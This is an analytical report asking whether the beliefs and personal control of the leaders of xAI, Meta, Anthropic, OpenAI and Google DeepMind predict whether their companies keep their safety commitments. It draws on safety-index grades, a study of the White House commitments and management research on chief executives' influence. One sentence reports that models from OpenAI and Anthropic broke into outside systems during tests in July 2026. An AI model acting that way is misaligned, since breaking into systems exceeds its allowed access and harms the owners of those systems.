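# Do AI Company Leaders' Beliefs and Control Predict Whether Safety Commitments Are Kept?

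## The question and the five leaders

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made public promises about how they will test them, protect them from theft, report on them and, in some cases, stop work on them. The early promises had little legal force, and the companies have kept them unevenly. The companies' leaders may be part of the explanation. Perhaps a company keeps its safety promises when its leader fears what AI could do, and perhaps it matters whether anyone can overrule that leader.

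Elon Musk's case counts against the first idea, that leaders' beliefs predict whether safety commitments are kept. In 2014 he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. In September 2026, according to Business Standard, he endorsed an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, that called for slowing down frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. Yet xAI, the AI company Musk founded in 2023, was one of three companies that got an F in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine developers that summer. Anthropic got the top grade, a C+, and Amodei voices much the same fear as Musk. Meta ranked three places above xAI, although its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called doomsday talk about AI "pretty irresponsible" in 2017.

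The index has a slant. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) points out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that worry. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risk, so a worried leader can raise the grade before the company has done anything. That makes xAI's F a little more surprising. But the index grades safety practice in general, which is different from measuring whether a company keeps its promises, the subject of this report.

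### What counts as a safety commitment

A safety commitment is a public promise by a developer about how it will test, secure, document, release or pause its AI systems. A general statement that the company cares about safety doesn't qualify, because nothing the company does could contradict it. Most safety commitments belong to one of three types.

The oldest are the eight White House commitments. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made them in July 2023, and nine more had signed by July 2024. xAI is not a signatory. The commitments include promises to red-team models (attack one's own system to find dangerous behaviour), to protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and to report publicly on what models can do and where they fail. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues,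 2025), the companies intended to follow the commitments until regulation covered the same issues, and the later repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI did not cancel them.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, this time including xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Their central promise was to publish a protocol for handling severe risks. Four more companies have joined since, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of such protocols in 2023.

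The third family consists of the protocols themselves, called safety frameworks. These are a company's published rules for which safeguards it must have when its models develop dangerous capabilities. A typical framework names a capability threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. The company tests its models against the threshold and, if a model reaches it, must have certain protections in place before going further. OpenAI's framework, in the version METR examined, had two levels. A model at the "High" level needed safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needed them during development. Many frameworks also contain a pause clause, a promise to stop training or release if safeguards are not adequate. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared in December 2025, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for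 halting development.

How much a framework binds a company depends heavily on its verbs. In that same comparison, Meta's framework committed that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk. xAI's described procedures that the company "may utilize", which promises so little that it is hard to break. These frameworks are also becoming less voluntary, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one.

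### Breaches, rollbacks and things nobody promised

A breach is an act or omission that violates a commitment while it is in force. For instance, the Seoul signatories promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In December 2025, METR found published frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. The other eight appear to have breached their commitment by omission.

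A rollback occurs when a company weakens or withdraws a commitment it made. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold, in some cases by making the pause depend on what competitors do. A rollback need not breach the commitment. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison allow for revisions, so a company can remove an inconvenient clause before it would have to comply with it. Critics may reasonably consider this worse than missing a deadline, but it is a different act and leaves different evidence.

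A company can also behave poorly without breaking a promise. xAI did not return the institute's 2026 survey, the first time it had failed to do so since the index began. Outsiders learned less as a result, and the company may deserve criticism, but it had not promised to complete the survey.

A safety failing is a breach only if the company had promised to avoid it. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a safety report. A company that had signed the White House commitments would have broken its promise on public reporting if it had done the same with a model that advanced the frontier. xAI had not signed them, so calling its omission a breach requires identifying another promise that it broke.

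Adherence is how far a company does what its commitments say, counting breaches and rollbacks separately. It is narrower than safety, because a company that promises almost nothing can keep every promise and still release dangerous products. Companies that promise more also have more chances to fail. Adherence is hard to observe from outside. Wang and colleagues gave a company a zero on an item whenever they found no public documentation that the company had done it, and they acknowledge that the companies had mostly never agreed to publish such documentation. Some companies may therefore have received zeros for commitments they kept.

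### Three candidate predictors

Stated concern is what a leader publicly says about the likelihood and severity of harm from advanced AI. It may not match private belief, and it changes over time, so any claim about it needs a date. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that he had seen little sense in slowing AI down when people proposed it in 2023, because models then could not yet act coherently on their own or do much damage. He now thinks the situation is "totally different".

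Public dismissal is a leader's public claim that such harm is implausible, exaggerated or not worth slowing down for. It differs from low concern, because a leader who never mentions the subject scores low on concern without dismissing anything. A leader can also be worried and still come close to dismissal, as Amodei did in 2023, when he objected to the timing but did not deny the danger. Enthusiasm is not dismissal either. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published an essay, credited in part to its chief executive Sam Altman, which argued for limits on how far superintelligence should outstrip people, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). That same week, Altman predicted at an Amazon conference that progress would speed up again in 2027 and promised models smarter than anything humanity knows of, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new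 renaissance'* (2026).

A leader's dismissal of AI risk is not a reliable warning sign. Of the companies whose leaders dismiss the risk, only Mistral, the French developer, is at the bottom of the index. The reviewers put it last and said its leadership consistently downplays frontier risk and at times dismisses it. But xAI also failed, though its leader has said for over a decade that the risk is serious.

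Personal control is a leader's power to set or reverse company policy without anyone else being able to stop it. Shareholder votes are the easiest evidence to find, but they are incomplete, because a chief executive without a majority may still have the final say on a particular decision. For example, the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews dangerous capabilities. A leader whom nobody can stop can keep an expensive promise despite investors' objections or drop it overnight, so control alone doesn't obviously make a company more or less likely to keep its promises. If control matters, it probably does so by magnifying whatever the leader already wants, which is a reason to consider it together with concern.

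### The five leaders

Musk is chief executive of SpaceX, which merged with xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI that July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). He has voiced strong concern and has nearly full control, with about 82 percent of SpaceX's votes, according to a Fortune figure cited in Engadget's *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger* (2026). This arrangement may change, as the boards of SpaceX and Tesla were still studying a merger in October (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Behind Elon Musk’s plans for a mega-merger of SpaceX and Tesla*).

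Zuckerberg founded Meta and is its chairman and chief executive. His shares carry extra votes, which give him a majority of the voting power. He has a similar degree of control to Musk but has said very different things about AI catastrophe.

Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which he founded in 2021 with six others, including his sister Daniela. The Irish Times (2026) noted in *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* that Anthropic was set to become the most valuable public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. His concern is as strong as Musk's, but he shares control. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven founders jointly hold 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, and each has one vote on how to use it. A separate trust can elect and remove a majority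 of the board.

Altman is chief executive of OpenAI and now describes AI risk much as Amodei does. OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023 but reinstated him within days, so the episode is mixed evidence about how much control he has.

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. He was chief executive of Google DeepMind until August 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told staff that Hassabis was handing over day-to-day operations and that Koray Kavukcuoglu would lead the laboratory and report to Pichai. They said the move would free Hassabis for larger questions about AI's future. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported it alongside model delays and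 a string of senior departures. This report treats Hassabis as the laboratory's chief executive for conduct before August 2026, though even then he worked inside a company that Pichai ran. He has warned that AI capabilities are outrunning researchers' understanding of them, but of the five leaders he perhaps has the least power to act on such a warning alone.

### Prediction and causation

A leader's trait predicts adherence to safety commitments if knowing the trait in advance helps someone guess the company's later conduct. This can be true even if the leader makes no difference. Suppose a founder who talks about catastrophe attracts employees who worry about it, and those employees are the ones who insist that the company keep its promises. The founder's speeches would then predict good adherence, but replacing the founder might change nothing for years.

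The leadership effect is the part of a company's conduct that would differ if another person led it under the same conditions. The main alternative is the incentive explanation, that competition, funding, business model and law account for a company's conduct regardless of who leads it. The retreat from pause pledges gives some support to the incentive explanation, because four companies weakened their pledges under leaders who differ a good deal in what they say and how much they control. A belief that only some of the four leaders hold probably does not explain why all four companies did so.

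Timing is another difficulty because events also shape what leaders say. In July 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests, and by mid-September Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis were all backing restraint. The institute had stopped collecting evidence for its index on 3 June, so what leaders said in September can't have predicted its grades, and a fair test has to rely on earlier statements.

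The sample is also very small. Three yes-or-no traits make eight possible combinations, and five leaders can cover at most five of them. Zuckerberg is the only one of the five known for public dismissal, so any apparent effect of dismissal could as easily come from something else distinctive about Meta, such as the advertising business that funds its AI research.

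## How well each company has kept its commitments

Two published comparisons cover the five companies between them. Wang and colleagues scored the signatories of the White House commitments on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since December 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI score higher than Meta in both, and xAI, which only the index includes, scores poorly. Neither comparison counts breaches or rollbacks, so both are rough guides to whether companies kept their commitments.

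### The White House commitments

The eight White House commitments are vague, so Wang and colleagues split the text into 30 yes-or-no items they could score, each a verbatim excerpt. The commitment on outside bug-finders, for example, became two items: whether the company offers bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses, and whether its existing bug bounty programme covers AI systems. Two team members independently scored all sixteen signatories on every item. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, which the team calls substantial agreement, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The two scorers differed on about one score in four, partly because it was unclear what the companies had promised.

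The scores are based only on the companies' own disclosures, not on leaks, press reports or outside analysis. The average was 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80.0 and Google at 76.7. Meta scored 66.7 percent, and Apple came last at 13.3. xAI never signed the commitments, so the study offers no evidence about Musk.

| Commitment (number of items) | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
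|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (3) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Information sharing (4) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Security of model weights (3) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Third-party reporting of flaws (2) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Watermarking and provenance (4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Public reporting (7) | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Research on societal risks (4) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Society's greatest challenges (3) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
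| Total (30) | 25 | 24 | 23 | 20 |

OpenAI leads Anthropic by one item, and only because of the last commitment in the table. That commitment covers support for work on problems such as climate change and cancer, training for students and workers, and helping citizens understand AI. Anthropic got no points for it. These activities are worthwhile but have little to do with whether a model is dangerous, and without them Anthropic leads by 24 items to 23. On the other hand, Anthropic got all four watermarking points without making any image or audio generators, because Wang and colleagues gave credit when a commitment didn't apply to a company.

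Meta may have scored zero on model weights because it had less to protect and less to disclose. The commitment covers proprietary and unreleased weights, and at the time Meta let anyone download the weights of its main models.

The widest gap in the study is between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, and the other companies. The forum's six members had the six highest scores and averaged 74.4 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent. The members are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft (73.3 percent) and Amazon (66.7 percent, the same as Meta). Among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, an explanation based on leaders has to account for differences of at most 17 points, about half the gap between members and non-members.

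### The AI Safety Index

The index covers more ground and relies more on judgement. Staff at the Future of Life Institute collect evidence on each company and arrange it in grading sheets for six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Reviewers give each company a letter grade in the domains they know about, on a scale where an F is worth 0 and an A+ is worth 4.3. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the domain grades. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C means the panel agreed or split between Bs and Ds.

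| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | C (2.13) | D+ (1.32) | D+ (1.55) | F (0.65) | D- (0.75) |
| July 2025 | C+ (2.64) | C (2.10) | C- (1.76) | D (1.06) | D (1.23) |
| December 2025 | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.08) | D (1.10) | D (1.17) |
| July 2026 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |

The first row comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). Comparisons between editions are approximate because the panel and the indicators have changed. The first edition had 42 indicators, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*, and the next three had 33, 35 and 37. The letter grades can also exaggerate small changes in score. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C in July 2026 after losing 0.03 points, and one passage of the institute's report still lists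 the new score as a C+.

Anthropic has led every edition, and its score has hardly changed since mid-2025. OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind in the second edition and has stayed ahead. Meta and xAI have been the bottom two of these five companies every time, and their leaders have the firmest personal control. This fits the idea that control matters, but two companies are weak evidence, and they have more in common than a powerful founder.

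The largest recent change was also in the lower ranks, where Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh between December 2025 and July 2026. Only 0.07 points separated the two companies in December. Meta then gained 0.22 points and xAI lost 0.52. Most of xAI's loss came from lower grades in governance (D to F) and information sharing (C to D).

Part of the explanation may be which companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. xAI answered for the December edition and Meta did not, and the reverse was true in 2026. Answering is itself one of the indicators, and the answers also supply evidence for others, including one that tracks the Seoul commitments. In December the institute listed xAI's safety framework as substantially implemented, based on xAI's own word, and said that the extent of Meta's implementation was unclear. Seven months later, it listed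 Meta's framework as "substantially implemented" and xAI's as only in progress, though xAI presumably had not dismantled its framework in the meantime.

The reviewers also had more serious complaints about xAI. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure connecting the framework's danger thresholds to release decisions. The survey alone therefore probably does not explain the fall.

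Musk and Zuckerberg ran their companies throughout this period. Their firm control stayed the same, so it can't by itself explain why one company's grade rose while the other's fell. It could still help explain why both began so far behind.

### Why neither source counts breaches

Wang and colleagues measured disclosure, so companies that did not disclose real precautions lost points. The method can also be too generous, because it gave credit for helpful steps even when a company also acted against the same goal. For example, Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

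A zero may also reflect a gap in what a company promised. The companies that signed in July 2023 made promises about models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, but Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024. If that model trailed the frontier, the company may have promised nothing about it.

Public reporting is the part of the study closest to a test of adherence, because the companies did promise to publish. Anthropic met all seven items, Google met six, and OpenAI and Meta met five each. OpenAI's documents did not adequately cover its model's specific limitations or the uses it was suited to, and Meta's fell short on societal risks and adversarial testing. OpenAI came first overall but tied with Meta on the promise that outsiders can check most directly. Seven items are too few to rank companies confidently, but the tie is a reason to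 doubt that the overall scores show how well companies kept their promises.

Much of the index covers conduct that no company promised. Reviewers grade the quality of whistleblowing policies, performance on safety benchmarks and, since 2026, military work. xAI's F for current harms partly reflects reports that people used its Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of real people, including minors.

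Grades can also fail to reflect rollbacks that a count would include. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally, and one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said that this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Yet in the next edition, Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from a C+ to a B-, and its overall score fell by only 0.01. The reviewers also valued the framework's detail and its provisions for outside review, which apparently outweighed the lost promise.

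The Seoul indicator comes closest to recording broken commitments. The 2026 sheet lists Z.ai, a Chinese developer, and Mistral as signatories that have not published the framework they promised. But each reviewer combines this indicator with nine others into a single letter grade. The record is also not entirely reliable, since the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 sheet listed Z.ai's framework as published. All five companies discussed here have published a framework, so the indicator does little to distinguish them.

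A company's score can depend heavily on whether researchers measure disclosure or practice. The evidence in the White House study ends in December 2024, when the first edition of the index appeared, so the two cover roughly the same period. OpenAI got the highest score of sixteen companies in the White House study but a D+ in the index, behind Google DeepMind. Meta met two thirds of the White House items and got an F from the index's panel. A theory about leaders could therefore fit the scores in only one of the two.

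### Using the index to test beliefs

Using the index's grades to test whether leaders' stated concern predicts safety is circular, because the grades partly measure that concern. For the indicator that the Future of Life Institute calls "Extreme-Risk Transparency & Engagement", reviewers judge how often, how specifically and how prominently a company and its leaders talk about catastrophic outcomes. If two companies behaved identically, but one chief executive warned that AI could kill everyone and the other called such warnings silly, the first company would tend to get a better grade. Concern would then appear to predict safety even though it had made no difference to what the companies did.

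The evidence sheet for this indicator describes Anthropic's leaders as among the most consistent communicators of extreme risk. It notes that Musk has a record of raising concerns but that xAI itself says little. It also notes that Zuckerberg and Meta's former chief scientist argued against these concerns more strongly than leaders of any other major company. A low grade for Meta in this domain therefore isn't independent evidence that companies with dismissive leaders are less careful, because the grade is partly based on that dismissiveness.

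Meta's recent improvement raises the same difficulty. Its grade for information sharing rose from a D- to a D+ in 2026, and the new evidence on extreme risk includes remarks by Alexandr Wang, who now leads its AI work. He gave one of the cited warnings, about rogue actors using superintelligence to engineer bioweapons, before he joined the company. Meta may have gained credit for hiring someone who had already expressed concern. Hiring him could be a good sign for Meta's future conduct, but it is little evidence of whether the company kept its promises.

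The indicators also reflect the institute's campaigning. One is whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, the institute's own call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. No corporate leader at any of the five companies has signed it, so this indicator probably has little effect on their ranking.

Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights. Mistral has an interest in saying so, but the complaint has some merit, and it applies to Meta's earlier grades too. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights. There is real disagreement about whether open release makes AI safer or more dangerous, and a company can favour it without breaking any commitment.

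Musk donated $10 million to the institute in 2015 for research on keeping AI beneficial. xAI has never scored above a D, so there is little sign that the donation led to favourable treatment. The institute's staff choose the indicators and gather the evidence, while the outside panel decides the grades.

The five companies stay in the same order when the two domains that could make the comparison circular are left out. Information sharing includes the indicator on leaders' statements, and companies also earn credit in existential safety for publicly engaging with the danger. The letter grades in the other four domains average 2.68 for Anthropic, 2.15 for OpenAI, 2.00 for Google DeepMind, 1.25 for Meta and 0.43 for xAI. This rough check suggests that circularity does not produce the order.

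This check can't fully remove the influence of leaders' statements on the grades. Each reviewer received all the evidence sheets, so someone grading Anthropic's risk assessments could also read Amodei's warnings, and a good impression in one domain may have raised the grade in another. This bias is unlikely to explain the gap between Google DeepMind and xAI, which is more than a full letter grade, but it could plausibly explain much of the 0.38-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

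## What research on chief executives says about corporate rule-breaking

Five companies are too few to show whether leaders' beliefs shape their companies' conduct. Management researchers have studied a similar question in thousands of ordinary companies since the 1980s. They generally find that chief executives matter, though their estimates of the effect's size vary about fivefold. They also find that a leader's traits predict a company's good works more consistently than its misdeeds.

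### From a leader's values to a company's conduct

Much of this research starts from upper echelons theory. Hambrick and Mason (1984) claimed in *Upper Echelons* that top managers' background characteristics partly predict a company's strategic choices and performance.

The theory rests on bounded rationality, the idea that nobody can take in and weigh everything relevant to a decision. Executives receive far more information than they can absorb, so they notice only some of it. Managers' values, knowledge and assumptions then affect how they interpret a situation, according to Bekos and Chari (2026) in *Upper Echelons Theory*. That interpretation shapes their decision, which in turn affects the company's results.

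Suppose a test shows that a new AI model gives a novice some help in making a weapon. A chief executive who has worried about catastrophe for years may treat the result as an early warning and delay the release, while another may consider the test overcautious and go ahead. Both may honestly believe they are following the company's safety framework. If the theory is right, leaders' beliefs should matter most where a commitment leaves room for judgement, as many do.

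Researchers can rarely observe how a leader sees things. They usually measure a trait, such as education or political leaning, and an outcome, and then infer that the leader's way of seeing things connected the two. But the two may be connected in other ways. For example, a board may have picked a chief executive because that person already agreed with its plans.

Leaders also need freedom to act on their values, which Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein called managerial discretion in 1987. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) describes several views of how much discretion executives have. In one, markets and technology dictate the sensible choice, so any competent manager will make it and it doesn't matter who leads. In another, managers can impose their own style when boards and shareholders supervise poorly, so their influence should grow as supervision weakens. In a third, boards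 choose managers whose style suits a change the company needs, so the new leader brings the change about but did not originate it.

Discretion depends on more than personal control, so a leader can have full control of a company and still have little discretion. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so no shareholder can overrule him, but competitors, regulators and the supply of chips still limit what he can do. The country matters too. Quigley et al. (2021) cite evidence that chief executives' influence on performance varies between countries, which is consistent with laws and customs allowing them different amounts of discretion.

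### How much chief executives matter

If a company borrows heavily for ten years under one chief executive, the cause could be the executive or the company. Bertrand and Schoar separated the two by following slightly over 500 top managers who had spent at least three years at each of two or more large American companies between 1969 and 1999. If a manager leaves a company that borrows heavily and the next company then starts borrowing more, the manager probably caused the increase.

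Bertrand and Schoar's equation, slightly simplified, is y = α + γ + βX + λ + ε, where y is a company's policy in a given year, such as its level of debt. The term α captures whatever affected all companies that year, γ the company's lasting characteristics, and βX its changing circumstances, such as its earnings. The manager's contribution is λ, and ε is what remains unexplained. Bertrand and Schoar compared how well the equation fitted with and without λ.

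Adding the managers to the equation raised the share of variation it explained by a little over four percentage points on average. The gain was about 11 points for acquisitions and for diversification into new lines of business, but only two points for debt. Individual managers could still differ widely. The average company made 0.7 acquisitions a year, and managers in the top quarter for acquisitions added about 0.44 to that, while those in the bottom quarter subtracted about 0.49.

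Bertrand and Schoar checked whether each manager's style was already visible at the second company in the three years before the manager arrived. They found almost no trace of it, which makes it less likely that boards had already begun the changes themselves. But boards don't hire at random, and Bertrand and Schoar say they are not estimating managers' causal effect.

The method also cannot statistically separate a manager's habits from the company's if the manager has worked at only one company. This is a serious obstacle to studying founders such as Zuckerberg, who has run Meta throughout its existence, so there is no period under another chief executive to use as a comparison.

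Other studies estimate the "CEO effect", the share of variation in companies' performance associated with differences between chief executives. Most put it near 15 percent. In 2014 Markus Fitza argued that much of this was luck. His study covered the 1,500 largest American companies from 1993 to 2012, according to Carrier Management (2015). Many chief executives last only a few years, and a company can easily have a few good or bad years by chance. Similarly, if a thousand people each roll a die three times, some will average five and others two, and a careless analyst might mistake the difference for skill.

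Fitza measured a CEO effect of 17.7 percent in companies' return on assets, which is profit relative to what a company owns. He then replaced the real returns with random numbers, kept everything else the same and repeated the analysis 100 times. It should have found no effect in the random data, but it found an average effect of 13.3 percent. He concluded that only 3.9 to 5.0 percent could be clearly distinguished from chance.

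Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, reproduced both results but interpreted them differently. An equation with thousands of variables, one for each chief executive, will always fit some random noise. When they used adjusted R-squared, a standard correction that penalises an equation for each added variable, the effect in the random data disappeared, but most of the effect in the real data remained. They also tried multilevel modelling, which accounts for the grouping of chief executives within companies and companies within industries.

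| Analysis | CEO effect in real data | CEO effect in random data |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza (2014) | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin, uncorrected | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, adjusted R-squared | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that the effect is still mostly chance under more realistic assumptions about how chance works. The objection has some force because a surge in demand can raise profits for several years in a row, whereas random numbers drawn afresh each year have no such streaks. A method that passes the random-number test might therefore still mistake a lucky streak for skill. However, FORRT's *Toward more accurate contextualization of the CEO effect on firm performance* records a 2022 replication by Keller and colleagues that used another technique and generally confirmed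 a high CEO effect, though it attributed more to the company than the original study had.

Chief executives therefore plausibly account for roughly 4 to 22 percent of the variation in company performance, which leaves most of it to other causes. The estimate also depends on the order in which researchers enter the factors into the analysis. The CEO effect rose from 18 to 52.8 percent when Quigley and Graffin entered chief executives into the uncorrected analysis before years, industries and companies instead of after them. Much of the variation could evidently be attributed to either the leader or the setting.

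In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) came closer to an experiment by studying what happens when chief executives go into hospital, using data on 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012. Companies choose their leaders but not when those leaders fall ill, so each company can be compared with itself when the same chief executive is present and when they are absent.

At the Danish firms studied, chief executives' hospital stays had a significant effect on profitability and investment, while those of other senior executives had no similar effect on performance. The effect was larger for younger chief executives, in growing companies, in family-controlled companies and in industries that depend heavily on skilled people. AI developers are growing quickly and depend on a small supply of expert researchers, so their leaders may matter more than average. However, the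 Danish firms were small and medium-sized (INSEAD, 2020), and a large company such as Alphabet may find it easier to cover for a chief executive who is sick for a month.

The hospital study shows that companies do worse when their leader is absent, but not what a leader with different beliefs would have done, which is what the leadership effect is about. A company could depend heavily on its chief executive even if every plausible candidate for the job would make the same safety decisions.

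People also tend to give leaders too much credit and too much blame. James Meindl and colleagues called this the romance of leadership in 1985. Quigley and Hambrick (2015) found that the measured CEO effect in America had grown over six decades, but did not rule out that people had also come to romanticise chief executives more. Yet Quigley et al. (2017) reported that the share of magazine covers featuring a single chief executive peaked in the early 1950s, at nearly 60 percent. If chief executives mattered less then than they do now, press attention is a poor guide to their influence. AI companies have unusually famous leaders, so outsiders may well overestimate how much depends on them.

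Profit is a hard test of a leader's influence, however, because customers, rivals and luck also affect it. Leaders have much more direct influence over whether to release a model or publish a report. A leader who explains 10 percent of a company's profits might explain far more of its safety decisions.

### Traits and misconduct

According to *Enhancing and Transcending the Self* (Pichler, Chu and Nadkarni, 2024), research on corporate fraud focuses on circumstances, mainly economic pressure and corporate governance, and tends to assume that all executives react to these in the same way. A review of chief executives' wrongdoing published by the London School of Economics (LSE) uses a model from auditing that also includes psychology, in which misconduct depends on pressure, opportunity and rationalisation. For AI developers, competition would create the pressure, personal control would add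 opportunity, and a leader's beliefs could either give them a reason to resist or help them rationalise giving in.

Researchers have linked overconfidence to misconduct. Schrand and Zechman (2011), in *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting*, examined 49 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had pursued over their accounts. In about a quarter of the cases, including Enron and Tyco, the misstatements met the legal standard of intent. In the rest, the first misstatement reflected optimism and was not necessarily deliberate. But a company that overstates its profit one year has to make up the difference the next, and if the profits it hoped for don't arrive, its executives must either admit the error or lie. Schrand and Zechman argue that overconfident executives are more likely to make the optimistic first misstatement that can lead to this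 choice.

Executives' conduct outside work also appears to matter. Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015), in *Executives' "off-the-job" behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk*, examined executives' past legal infractions and ownership of luxury goods, and found that chief executives and finance chiefs with a legal record were more likely to commit fraud. Accounting Today's *Executives' Off-the-Job Behavior Could Indicate Fraud*, describing a 2011 draft of the study, put the increase at about 120 percent for companies whose chief executive had a record. Fraud is rare, so it would still be uncommon at these companies. If one in a hundred companies committed fraud when the chief executive had a clean record, the figure would imply about two in a hundred when the chief executive did not.

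Davidson and colleagues found no relation between executives' ownership of luxury goods and their own tendency to commit fraud, but chief executives who owned such goods oversaw looser controls. A leader can thus raise the risk of rule-breaking without breaking any rules, by neglecting the people and procedures that would prevent it. Something similar could happen at an AI company whose leader sincerely believes in its safety commitments but never funds the team meant to carry them out.

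*CEO Characteristics and Corporate Social Responsibility and Irresponsibility* (Ozgen, Sim and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence, combining the results of 420 studies. Corporate social responsibility, or CSR, covers voluntary good works such as environmental projects and help for local communities. Irresponsibility covers conduct that may harm workers, customers or society. Ozgen explained in Stevens News' *Are CEO Characteristics Related to a Company's Social Impact?* that different groups of scholars had studied the two and seldom talked to each other.

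Ozgen and colleagues found that most of the chief executive traits they examined were related to corporate social responsibility (CSR), but the links to irresponsibility were less consistent. Only three traits were linked to both more responsibility and less irresponsibility: gender, political connections and political liberalism. More educated chief executives, for example, led companies that did more good works, with no matching reduction in harm. Companies whose chief executives had been in the job longer did fewer good works and less harm.

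Narcissistic chief executives led companies that did more of both. Other findings on narcissism are also mixed. Smith School of Business' *When Narcissism is a CEOs Kryponite*, an article about a 2025 study of insider trading, mentions research linking narcissism to higher returns on assets and to poor financial reporting. A narcissistic leader might enjoy announcing ambitious safety commitments and be equally willing to ignore them, so outsiders could learn little from the announcement alone.

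For AI developers, the most useful result is probably that good works and misconduct are separate and have separate causes. Evidence that worried leaders fund more safety research would not show that they breach fewer commitments. The AI Safety Index combines good works and misconduct in a single grade, so it could hide this difference.

### Political values and power

The closest analogue to stated concern about AI is a chief executive's politics. In *Political Ideologies of CEOs* (2013), Chin, Hambrick and Treviño asked whether liberal chief executives put more emphasis on corporate social responsibility than conservative ones. They judged executives' politics from donations made before taking the job. Donations are useful evidence of belief because they cost money, and those made years earlier can't have been attempts to justify what the company did later. Chief executives' statements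 about AI risk often lack both advantages.

The difference was clearest when profits were low. Liberal chief executives kept up CSR, while conservative ones, described as "fair weather supporters" in an extract published by Social Science Space (2013), cut back. An AI company faces a similar test when a rival is ahead and keeping a safety commitment would delay a model's release. The study gives some reason to expect that a leader who truly values safety would keep the commitment longer. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge in February 2026 looks like a counterexample, since Amodei is among the most worried leaders.

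Chin and colleagues also proposed that power strengthens the link between a chief executive's values and the company's conduct. A powerful liberal chief executive would then do more for CSR than a weak liberal one, and a powerful conservative would do less than a weak conservative. If the same holds for AI, firm control should make a worried leader's company safer and a dismissive leader's company less safe. xAI does not fit this prediction well, because its leader is worried and has firm control, but the company received a failing grade.

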